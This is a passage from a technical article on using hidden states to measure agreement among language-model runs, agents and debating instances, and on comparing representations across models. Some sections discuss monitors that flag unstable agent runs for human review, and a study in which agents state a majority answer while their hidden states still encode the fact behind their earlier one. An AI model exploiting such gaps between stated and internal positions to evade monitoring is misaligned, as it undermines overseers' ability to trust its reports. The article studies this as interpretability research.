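Patel's accuracy results therefore provide little evidence about whether rewarding diversity improves accuracy. In the first run, the weighted vote scored 87% and self-consistency with five samples scored 84%. In a second run, both scored 85%. Another version first makes the three vectors perpendicular, so every similarity is 0, all the weights are equal, and the result is an ordinary vote. It scored 83% and 84%.

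The weighted vote scored only 80% with the second encoder. Chance is a more likely explanation than the one Patel gave, that the encoder compresses the differences between copies. The encoder affects only the weights, which rarely change the outcome, and with 50 questions, each one moves the score by 2 points.

### When closeness supports an answer

Whether similar runs are good evidence depends on how their errors are related. If they make errors independently, each extra run adds information. If they tend to fail on the same questions, it adds less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes that N runs are worth as

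N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. With a ρ of 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6 votes. More runs help only up to a point, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 in this case. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the result as an "echo chamber", in which a shared bias moves many agents towards the same wrong answer.

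Using more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine language-model judges and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which means the panel provides only as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

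Measuring the correlation ρ requires questions with known answers, so that one can count how often two runs are wrong together. Cosine similarity is a different quantity, since two runs can have very similar vectors because both are right, or only because they are about the same question. There is therefore no justification for using Patel's 0.888 as ρ in the formula, which would make three copies worth 1.08 votes.

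The errors of repeated runs are correlated, even though the model samples each run separately, because the runs share a question and a model. If a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.7, about seven in ten runs will give that answer without influencing one another.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. They estimated how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated votes in which every sample is an independent draw from those frequencies. For five open-weight models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced practically all of the observed agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on AIME problems. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so these lower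 figures may not be due to the model.

Voting over more samples makes such errors more likely. If each run has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 70% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over 64 runs is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for ways to spot these questions in advance with little compute, but neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token worked.

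Hidden states probably have the same weakness. If a model reaches the same wrong answer for the same reason in each run, its hidden states are likely to be similar across runs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a model is "confidently and systematically wrong".

Suppose several instances misread the theatre question, thinking that 4 seats are closed instead of 4 rows, and calculate 180 − 4 = 176. Their steps and hidden states would be nearly the same. Instances A and B, which reached the correct 120 by different methods, would probably be farther apart. Representation Consistency would then favour 176, although two different routes to 120 are better evidence than several repetitions of one misreading. Similarly, in Wawer and Chudziak's moderation study, humans were least divided on comments where the agents agreed for different reasons.

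Closeness supports an answer only if groups of correct runs are close more often than groups of wrong runs. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right before we look at the distances, and groups of correct runs are close 60% of the time. If errors are mostly random slips, groups of wrong runs might be close only 20% of the time. Finding a close group then raises the chance that its answer is right to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If errors mostly come from a shared misreading, groups of wrong runs might be close 80% of the time, and finding a close group lowers the chance to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%.

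The small gains in Jiang and colleagues' tests suggest that their questions were, on average, nearer to the first case. This may not hold for harder questions or another model, so anyone using the method should check it on similar questions with known answers. They should compare groups of the same size, because larger groups are more often right whatever their similarity.

Encouraging runs to differ is no simple remedy either. *Model Capability Dominates* reports a failed attempt to make errors less correlated in competition maths by giving each run a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Different instructions can change the written steps without correcting the misunderstanding behind them.

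## Following agreement through agent runs and conversations

Methods for choosing among answers use hidden states only after the runs have finished. Comparing these states at every step might show when an agent's runs begin to behave alike, or when two instances in a conversation come to agree.

### Ten runs of one agent

Mehta and Datta studied an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B. In each of up to 25 steps, the model writes a thought, chooses an action and receives an observation. It can search, retrieve a document or finish with an answer. The 100 test questions came from HotpotQA, where questions often require facts from several documents. Half were easy comparisons with yes-or-no answers, and half were hard questions that needed at least two retrievals. Mehta and Datta ran the agent ten times on each question and got 988 usable runs.

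At each step, they took the hidden state at the last token the model had written and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs on the same question. This score is meant to measure whether the runs have settled into similar internal states, which they call representational commitment.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, use "commitment" to mean the point at which a single run settles on a choice. They interrupted a run's reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move in a grid world. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Mehta and Datta use the term differently. They compare runs with each other, so they don't observe when a single run settles on a choice.

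To measure how stable the agent's behaviour was, they divided the standard deviation of the run lengths by their mean. Two runs of 12 and 13 steps have a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives 0.04. Runs of 5 and 25 steps give 0.67. This measure is coarse because two runs can take the same number of steps but do different things. They also counted how many of the ten runs had distinct sequences of actions. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71).

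At step 4 and layer 40, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable run lengths, with a correlation of −0.35. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. This pattern did not appear at steps 1 and 2. Mehta and Datta found it by testing 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained statistically significant after correction for that many tests.

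The correlation was also negative in other settings. The table gives the strongest reported result for each, which somewhat exaggerates the effect because the best step and layer differed between settings.

| Model and questions | Step | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, HotpotQA | 4 | 64 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B, HotpotQA | 5 | 16 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 3 | 72 | −0.83 |

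Part of the correlation may be built into the measurement. If some runs finish at step 4 while others keep searching, their lengths differ, and their hidden states at that step probably differ too because they are writing different actions. Many HotpotQA runs seem to end around step 4, since 94 questions had at least two usable states at that step but only 65 did at step 5. StrategyQA runs averaged 5.1 steps, so some may well have been finishing at step 3. Repeating the analysis without the finishing steps would show how much of the correlation remains.

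### What the controls rule out

Mehta and Datta tested several other explanations, mostly with partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two quantities are related after removing what a third predicts.

| Test at step 4, layer 40 | Correlation with variability in run length |
|---|---|
| Activation similarity alone | −0.35 |
| After removing accuracy and difficulty | −0.45 |
| After removing overlap in which documents the runs retrieved | −0.31 |
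| After removing overlap in the full retrieved text | +0.09 (not distinguishable from 0) |
| Easy questions only | −0.57 |
| Hard questions only | −0.02 |

Removing accuracy and difficulty made the correlation stronger. It should have weakened if the correlation arose because easy questions make both hidden states and behaviour more uniform. Question length, context size and the length of the thought at step 3 barely predicted variability, so they can't explain the correlation either. It also doesn't come from the runs merely ending on the same token, because at layer 0, where the state reflects only the token itself, the correlation in Llama was positive (+0.47).

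Retrieved text is a much better explanation. Runs that read the same documents have similar contexts, and therefore similar hidden states, and are also likely to proceed in the same way. Mehta and Datta measured text overlap with TF-IDF, which compares word counts and gives rarer words more weight. Overlap in what the runs read during the first three steps correlated with variability at −0.63, much more strongly than activation similarity did.

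The formula for a partial correlation shows how this can absorb the effect. If A is activation similarity, B is variability and C is text overlap, then

r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

With r_AB = −0.35 and r_BC = −0.63, the result is zero if activation similarity and text overlap correlate at 0.55. A correlation that high is quite plausible, since the model computes its hidden states from the retrieved text.

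The agent's own processing may still matter despite this control, because the agent chooses its searches. If it interprets a question the same way in two runs, it tends to retrieve the same text in both, so controlling for text overlap also removes part of the effect of that shared interpretation. But if the aim is only to predict whether runs will behave alike, comparing the text the agent has read in each run is simpler and works better than comparing hidden states.

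The association also disappears on hard questions, where a warning about unstable runs would be most useful. The partial correlation of −0.45 doesn't show this because it combines easy and hard questions.

### Stable behaviour is not agreement or correctness

Activation similarity did not predict whether the ten runs gave the same answer (r = −0.13, not distinguishable from zero). So even where similarity predicts that runs will take a similar number of steps, it doesn't predict that they will agree.

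Similarity also failed to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the runs mostly answered correctly, and 0.932 on the 21 where they mostly gave the same wrong answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference was not statistically significant. This gives no reason to treat high similarity as a sign of correctness, though it doesn't prove that the groups are equal.

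Some questions in the wrong group may be mislabelled, however. This analysis counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word, and Llama's accuracy was 70%. The later prompt experiment also accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference. Without any added prompt, accuracy in that experiment was 92%, and only 4 of 100 questions were consistently wrong. Some of the 21 "confidently wrong" questions may therefore have had correct answers in a different form, and this mislabelling would make the two groups overlap.

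Mehta and Datta also discuss premature commitment, in which an agent settles on a course too early to use later evidence. Showing this would require a case where the agent ignores evidence that should have changed its course, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't include one.

### Predicting stability from three partial runs

If similar states at step 4 correlate with stable behaviour, a monitor could run an agent a few times, stop each run after four steps and decide whether the question needs more runs or human review. Mehta and Datta trained a simple classifier to do this. Its AUROC was 0.81 with three partial runs per question, 0.91 with five and 0.97 with ten.

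The 0.97 is for telling the most stable fifth of questions from the most variable fifth, leaving out the 60% in between. This is easier than the task a real monitor would face, because it would have to judge the middle questions as well. The 0.81 appears to come from the same easier task.

The next table compares this task with a median split, which divides all the questions into a more stable half and a less stable half. All figures are AUROCs with ten runs.

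| Input to the classifier | Llama, extremes | Llama, all | Qwen, extremes | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at layer 40 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Similarity at each recorded layer | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Main directions of variation in the states | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

For Llama, similarity at layer 40 was barely better than chance when all questions were included. The best result, 0.85, came from a classifier that used the states themselves instead of their similarity. That classifier may have been recognising the type of question, because the states varied most along a direction that nearly matched the difference between easy and hard questions.

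A baseline classifier that used only the number of documents in the context got an AUROC of 0.06 to 0.08, which would be excellent if its ranking were reversed. This is probably an artefact of testing on one question at a time and training on the rest. The number of documents barely correlated with variability (0.04), and a classifier with a useless input can only predict the share of stable questions in its training data. That share is slightly lower whenever the held-out question is stable, so the classifier ranks stable questions below unstable ones.

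These baselines leave out the most important comparison, which is text overlap. It was the best predictor in the main analysis, and a monitor could compute it from the same partial runs without access to hidden states.

### A prompt that makes runs more alike

Mehta and Datta then tried to make runs settle. After step 3, they instructed the agent in one group of runs to commit to one reasoning strategy. A second group got filler text of the same length that told the agent to carry on as normal, and a control group got no added text. All three groups continued from the same earlier steps, so what the agent had already read could not explain differences between them.

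| | Control | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variability in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Share of distinct action sequences | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler. The filler controls for the length of the added text, so this difference must come from the prompt's content. But the filler's instructions to take time and proceed in whatever way seemed most appropriate may have encouraged more varied behaviour. Compared with the control, the commitment prompt reduced variability by only 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

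Adding the same filler text to every run raised activation similarity from 0.922 to 0.979, but behaviour became slightly more variable, if it changed at all. A rise in similarity may therefore reflect only shared text.

The prompt did not improve accuracy. All four questions that the control runs consistently got wrong stayed wrong, and Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt generally because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation.

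### Two instances arguing with each other

Conversations allow a more direct test, because the instances' replies show whether they agree. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two instances of a model discuss a choice between two options, such as whether to charge nothing or at least $200 an hour for solving world hunger. Opposed persona prompts pushed the instances towards different options. In each of ten rounds, both instances replied at the same time and ended their replies with the letter of their chosen option, A or B. The researchers removed these letters before passing the replies on, so that only the arguments could reveal each instance's position to its partner.

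The experiment used three open models of 9 to 14 billion parameters and up to 300 scenarios from each of five datasets. Instead of measuring the distance between the two instances, the group looked for a direction in representation space that separates agreement from disagreement. They took the hidden state h at the token where an instance states its choice, 85% of the way through the layers. The label g was +1 if the choice matched the partner's previous one and −1 if it didn't. They then found the weights w that minimise

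sum of (g − (h − μ)·w)² + λ‖w‖²,

where μ is the average state and the term with λ keeps the weights small. Dividing w by its length gives the agreement direction u, and each state gets the score

z = (h − μ)·u.

A high z means that the state resembles those from turns where the instances agreed.

This score was close to useless within single conversations. It reversed direction at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and dataset. Random numbers would reverse about as often, because the second of three random values is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. The stated choices were much steadier. An instance changed its choice about 2.5 times per conversation in Ministral, 1.3 times in Qwen and 0.3 times in Gemma.

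The score made more sense when Simhi and colleagues averaged it over all conversations at each turn. They first described stated agreement with a Markov model, in which the chance of agreeing at the next turn depends only on whether the pair agrees now. Suppose a disagreeing pair comes to agree with probability b, and an agreeing pair falls out with probability a. Among conversations that begin in disagreement, the share in agreement after t turns is then

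p(t) = b / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ).

With b = 0.2 and a = 0.1, 20% of pairs agree after one turn and 34% after two. The share approaches 67% as turns continue. This model's predictions were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a constant guess.

They then fitted a curve that converts p(t) into the average internal score:

average z = α p(t)^γ + β.

The curve did better than a flat line on held-out conversations for 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Ministral, the average fit was 0.67 on a scale where a flat line scores 0.5. This average fell to 0.42 when the group shuffled the labels before looking for the direction.

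This is modest evidence that the direction is related to agreement. The shuffled labels show that an arbitrary direction would not give this result. But each curve has three adjustable numbers and only about nine points to fit, and both quantities tend to rise during a conversation, so a flexible curve can often match them. More importantly, an average over many conversations doesn't show whether a particular pair agrees.

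### After a change of mind

Simhi and colleagues also compared the scores of instances that had just adopted their partner's choice with scores from conversations in which both sides had agreed from the start. The two sets were still distinguishable three turns after the change, although the difference shrank with each turn. They conclude that internal agreement lags behind stated agreement.

The way they trained the direction could also explain the lag. They used only turns before any instance had changed its choice, so all the examples of agreement came from conversations that began in agreement, and all the examples of disagreement came from conversations that began in disagreement. The direction may partly separate these two kinds of conversation. An instance that changes its choice still has the earlier dispute in its context, so its state would differ from the reference even if it now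 agreed completely. As more turns of agreement follow, the dispute makes up a smaller part of the context, which could produce the gradual decline. Training the direction on the first turn alone gave a similar lag, but it has the same problem.

The group also found that Qwen and Gemma used more hedging phrases after a change of mind. The increase may reflect instances announcing the change rather than lingering doubt, because the list of hedging phrases included ones such as "I was wrong" and "change my position".

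*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) provides better evidence that an instance can say it agrees while its hidden states still hold something that supports its earlier answer. Its questions relied on an intermediate fact that nobody ever wrote, such as "Spain" when the agent was asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The agent first answered alone, then answered again after scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome.

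When an agent gave in, Ni and Zou took its hidden state from just before the new answer and decoded it into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. They measured how often the original intermediate fact ranked in the top 100 and subtracted how often an unrelated fact of the same kind did. They repeated the test with the agent unable to see its own first answer.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
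|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in, own answer visible | 8% | 39% | 25% | 90% |
| Original fact, own answer visible | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Gave in, own answer hidden | 89% | 73% | 36% | 71% |
| Original fact, own answer hidden | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The second test shows that the agents did not merely recover the fact from their own earlier answer. They can work it out from the question while stating the majority's answer. Ni and Zou stress that this doesn't mean the agents still believe their original answer.

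A low score is not evidence of a real change of mind either. When a coordinator told agents which answer to give regardless of what they believed, the score fell to between 0.00 and 0.04 in three of the four models. Those agents had not been persuaded, and they may not have worked out the fact.

Taking agents' votes from their hidden states was also no more accurate than taking them from their stated answers. Ni and Zou compared the two in a separate free debate. After the first round of discussion, the most common vote from hidden states was correct on 69% to 79% of questions, and the most common stated answer was correct on 71% to 81%.

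### A trained direction or a plain distance

Mehta and Datta's similarity is a plain distance. It needs no labels, but, as with planners and critics, it mixes the difference of interest with every other difference between two states. Simhi and colleagues' score is trained, so it needs labels but can ignore most of those other differences, including the topic.

But if most of the examples labelled as agreeing also concern one topic, the trained direction may mix agreement with topic. The direction can also change during a conversation. When Simhi and colleagues trained a separate direction for each turn, neighbouring turns had the most similar directions, and those from the first few turns differed most from the rest.

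The meaning of a direction can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model debated whether they were conscious. On questions about consciousness, the answers that the direction classified as true flipped depending on which side the model was playing. In other conversations, the classification flipped for answers about the topic under discussion but stayed mostly the same for answers to general science questions.

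Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was adapting to a role, not changing what it knew. If an agreement direction behaves similarly, the same score may mean different things for an instance playing a critic and one playing an advocate. Checking the direction on neutral examples would not reveal the problem, because the direction can stay stable on general questions and still flip on the disputed one.

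*Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (2026) fits a linear map with an added constant to predict one model's future hidden states from its partner's current ones. Good predictions show that the two sets of states are related, but not necessarily that the models agree, since a reply that attacks an argument also depends on that argument.

The better method depends on the available data. If people have marked agreement turn by turn in a set of conversations, a trained direction can at least be tested on new topics and roles. Without such labels, plain distance is the only one of the two methods that can be used, and it needs the controls that Mehta and Datta applied. These experiments do not support a verdict on a single pair of instances with either method.

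### Runs that start alike and then drift

Runs can also look consistent at first and diverge later. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested how agents respond to different versions of a question that have the same correct answer. Some versions changed the words, through paraphrases or synonyms. Others changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. Across ten models and three benchmarks, changing the words altered the agent's final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did.

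Zhang and Guo then examined 1,800 runs of an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B. Rewording left the first action stable, but from the second step on, the agent's thoughts diverged from the original run more than they did after a change in presentation. The gap in similarity was 5.6 points at step 2 and about 9 points at steps 3 and 4. They call this stealth divergence and write that the runs' "intermediate representations are already separating" while their actions still match.

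However, AgentDiff's "representations" are texts rather than hidden states. It records written thoughts, actions and observations, and compares steps by exact wording or TF-IDF. The study shows that written thoughts can diverge after a shared first action, but not that hidden states diverge earlier or more clearly than the text. Someone could test this by running the stored texts through the model and comparing hidden-state similarity with text similarity at each step.

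The drift itself is also less certain than the name suggests. In the original ten models, rewording affected significantly more of the later steps only on grade-school maths, with no clear effect on competition maths or HotpotQA. For the eleventh model, the gap in final answers was 1.1 percentage points in the settings where Zhang and Guo expected one, compared with 13.0 in the original models.

Repeated runs don't typically start with the same action either. An earlier study by Mehta, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), measured how often pairs of runs on the same question had matching actions. Llama's runs matched 38% of the time at step 1, 27% at step 2 and 13% at step 3, while Claude's still matched 74% of the time at step 2. Whether two runs "start alike" also depends on what counts as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the choice of tool from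 the arguments passed to it. If only the tool counts, two runs that begin by searching for different things would match.

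## Comparing models that do not share coordinates

The distances and trained directions discussed so far require hidden states measured along the same axes, and unrelated models don't share axes. To compare a Llama agent with a Qwen agent, researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how the hidden states for those inputs are positioned relative to one another within each model.

### Why a direct cosine is meaningless

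Two models that compute the same thing can have a cosine similarity of 0 if their axes differ by a quarter turn. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe even more freedom in a model's last step. Suppose a model computes its output as Wh, where h is the last hidden state and W is a matrix. For any invertible matrix V, a second model with states Vh and output matrix WV⁻¹ gives the same output, because

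WV⁻¹ × Vh = Wh.

Besides rotating the states, V could stretch them in some directions or reverse all their signs. If it reverses the signs, the cosine similarity between the two models' states is −1 for every input, even though the models always give the same output.

Reversing the signs or rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between a model's hidden states for two inputs. Researchers can therefore compare these distances across models without knowing how the axes correspond.

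### Four ways to compare arrangements

Let X be a table of one model's hidden states for n inputs, with one row per input, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other model. We first subtract each table's average row from all of its rows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines four widely used scores.

**Linear CKA** multiplies the states for inputs i and j number by number and adds up the results. Doing this for every pair gives each model an n-by-n table, K_X or K_Y. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

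CKA = (sum of K_X(i,j) × K_Y(i,j) over all i and j) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

**RSA** measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, ranks the distances from shortest to longest, and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = correlation between rank D_X(i,j) and rank D_Y(i,j) over all pairs i < j.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** (mKNN) finds the k inputs closest to each input i in both models, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share that they have in common:

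mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

**Procrustes** looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one model's points as close as possible to the other's:

Procrustes score = 1 − (smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all Q) / ‖Y‖.

It needs vectors of equal length, but one can add zeros to the shorter ones.

Suppose a model reads four texts, about theatre seats, cinema seats, baking a cake and baking bread. Its states are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so the first number separates seats from baking. The table compares this model with four altered copies. RSA uses Euclidean distance, and mKNN uses k = 1.

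| Altered copy | Average cosine | CKA | RSA | mKNN | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter turn, all numbers doubled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Second number doubled | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Second number multiplied by 4 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

The direct cosine is 0 for the first two copies, which arrange the texts exactly as the original does. It is 0.82 for the last copy, where theatre seats are closer to cake than to cinema seats.

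The scores differ in which changes to the hidden states affect them. Procrustes is unaffected only by rotations and reflections. CKA is also unaffected by overall scaling, but stretching the states in one direction changes it. RSA stays the same under any change that keeps all the distances in the same order. mKNN depends only on which inputs are among each input's k nearest neighbors, not on how close those neighbors are or where the other inputs lie.

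CKA also depends mainly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared vision models with language models and found that three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models could therefore get a high CKA by separating the same few broad topics, even if they arrange the texts within each topic differently.

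### The scores describe sets of inputs

None of these scores can show whether two models agree on a single question. With one input, each table has one row, and subtracting the average leaves only zeros. With 1,024 inputs, each input has little influence on the score. If two models stopped sharing any neighbours for the theatre question, that question's own contribution to the mKNN score would fall by at most 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

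A single question's part of the mKNN score is the share of its k nearest neighbours that the models have in common. A high value means that both models place the question near the same other questions, but they might still answer it differently. For example, both might place the theatre question near other problems about rows of seats, while one answers 120 and the other 110.

The Procrustes rotation Q can also be reused to compare states on a new question. One fits Q on many inputs, applies it to the second model's state for the new question, and computes the cosine similarity. McCann also used a fitted rotation to correct the mismatch between copies of Pythia-70m. The rotation needs testing on inputs not used to fit it, because when each state has more numbers than there are inputs, a rotation can bring even unrelated points close together. Once the axes match, cosine similarity has the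 same problems as within one model, including shared topics and the large common component.

What a score means also depends on the inputs. In most of this research, both models read the same finished texts, so a high score shows that they represent other people's writing similarly. To study the models' own reasoning, one could give both the same questions, let each write a solution, and take a readout from each solution. The rows would still match by question. But a high score could mean only that both models distinguish theatre questions from cake questions, which they could do without solving either in the same way.

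### Unrelated models can get high scores

Two models with nothing in common can reach a CKA of 0.8. Gröger and colleagues call the score expected from unrelated representations the null baseline, and they show that it depends on the models' width, which is the number of values in each hidden state.

As an idealised case, suppose every number in both models' states is an independent random draw from a normal distribution. With n inputs and d numbers per state, the expected CKA is about

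d / (n + d + 1).

If two models represent 800 inputs as independent random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, their CKA score is 0.84. Random vectors with this many numbers are nearly at right angles to each other and have nearly equal lengths, so both models place all the inputs at about the same distance from one another. CKA counts this as a shared arrangement.

The mKNN score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is 0.006 for k = 5 and 800 inputs. The baseline for RSA stays near zero because a correlation measures only whether the same pairs of inputs are relatively far apart or close together in both models. The baselines for Procrustes and CKA grow with width.

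Real hidden states have a much lower baseline than this calculation suggests, because they vary mainly in a limited number of directions. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly shuffling which inputs are paired:

average shuffled CKA = √(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1).

P is the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of directions in which the states vary. If a model's states vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, P is 20. Two such models would have a baseline of 20/799, or 0.025, however many numbers their states contain. In the random case, P is about 670. The example with four texts has too few inputs. For the last copy in the table, CKA averages 0.50 after shuffling, so a CKA of 0.58 is barely above chance.

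Wide hidden states can also make a real similarity look larger than it is. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models share a signal that would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the states get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

Searching over layers raises scores further. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the scores of unrelated layers averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of 1,024 independent scores would be about 0.13. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

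### Shuffling the pairing

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues keep each model's states as they are but shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other. The theatre question in the first model might then be paired with the cake question in the second. Any similarity that remains comes from the general shape of the two sets of points. They repeat this 200 to 500 times and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

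calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

With a τ of 0.84, a raw CKA of 0.86 becomes 0.125. If the raw score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffle uses the same new order for every layer, and τ is calculated from the highest score after each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest result isn't enough, because this still favors pairs that score high by chance.

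Which texts to shuffle depends on the question. Suppose two models read ten solutions to each of 80 problems. Shuffling all 800 texts tests whether the models share anything, and they would pass just by telling the problems apart. Shuffling only among the ten solutions to each problem holds the problem fixed and tests whether the models distinguish its solutions in similar ways. Gröger and colleagues also recommend restricted shuffles when inputs come in groups.

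CKA can also be corrected directly by leaving out each input's product with itself. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested this correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, using random tables with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended heavily on the number of columns, while the corrected version showed no similarity, as it should for random data. Wang and colleagues used the corrected version to compare readouts because ordinary CKA rose when they added noise to the states or shuffled which picture went with which caption.

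Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the corrected version can also be too low, and can approach zero for perfectly matched representations if researchers record only a few of the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but matters less for open-weight language models, where researchers can record every number in a hidden state.

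### Do models converge?

Much of the work on these scores concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, neural networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this were true of language models, there would be some reason to expect two capable models to represent the same question similarly.

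Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models, which read the captions, with 17 vision models, which processed the pictures. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. For the Procrustes figures, they used only four of the vision models.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
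|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or on how far apart the neighbours are. The name refers to Aristotle's interest in relations between things.

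All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above the shuffled baseline on both CKA and mKNN, so the models do have something in common, even where the trends in the table weaken or vanish. The trend in CKA weakened to a correlation of 0.45, and the trend in the corrected version of CKA vanished, falling from 0.65 to −0.01.

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed much of the trend. When the raw score is the highest over all layers, the layers with the highest baseline tend to determine τ, and they may not be the layers with the highest raw score. Suppose the highest CKA is 0.30 for a small model and 0.36 for a large one. If the highest baselines are 0.10 and 0.20, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the large model appears less similar. But if the layers that produced the raw scores both have a baseline of 0.05, calibrating with that baseline would give 0.26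 and 0.33, and the large model would still appear more similar.

This happened with real models in the LLaMA-1 family, where calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in CKA. It is therefore still unclear whether overall arrangements converge. Anyone comparing two models can avoid the problem by choosing the layers beforehand or on a separate set of inputs.

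Koepke and colleagues question the evidence from neighbours as well. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and two models may agree on a neighbour only because such a small set contains nothing closer. With 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since comparing ten neighbours among 15 million inputs tests much finer distinctions than comparing ten among 1,024.

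Overlaps were much higher for pairs of models that process the same kind of input, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. One pair was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, a family of language models. The weak agreement between pictures and text is therefore a poor guide to how similar two language models are. Reports of an mKNN score should also include both k and the number of inputs, because a score of 0.1 that is weak for a small set could be strong for a set of millions.

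### Agreement among the nearest texts

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with each other, ranging from BERT to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states over its tokens in the second-to-last layer.

They used a version of RSA that gives some pairs of sentences more weight than others. If u and v are the ranks of a pair's distance in the two models and w is its weight, then

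weighted RSA = sum of w(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √(sum of w(u − ū)² × sum of w(v − v̄)²),

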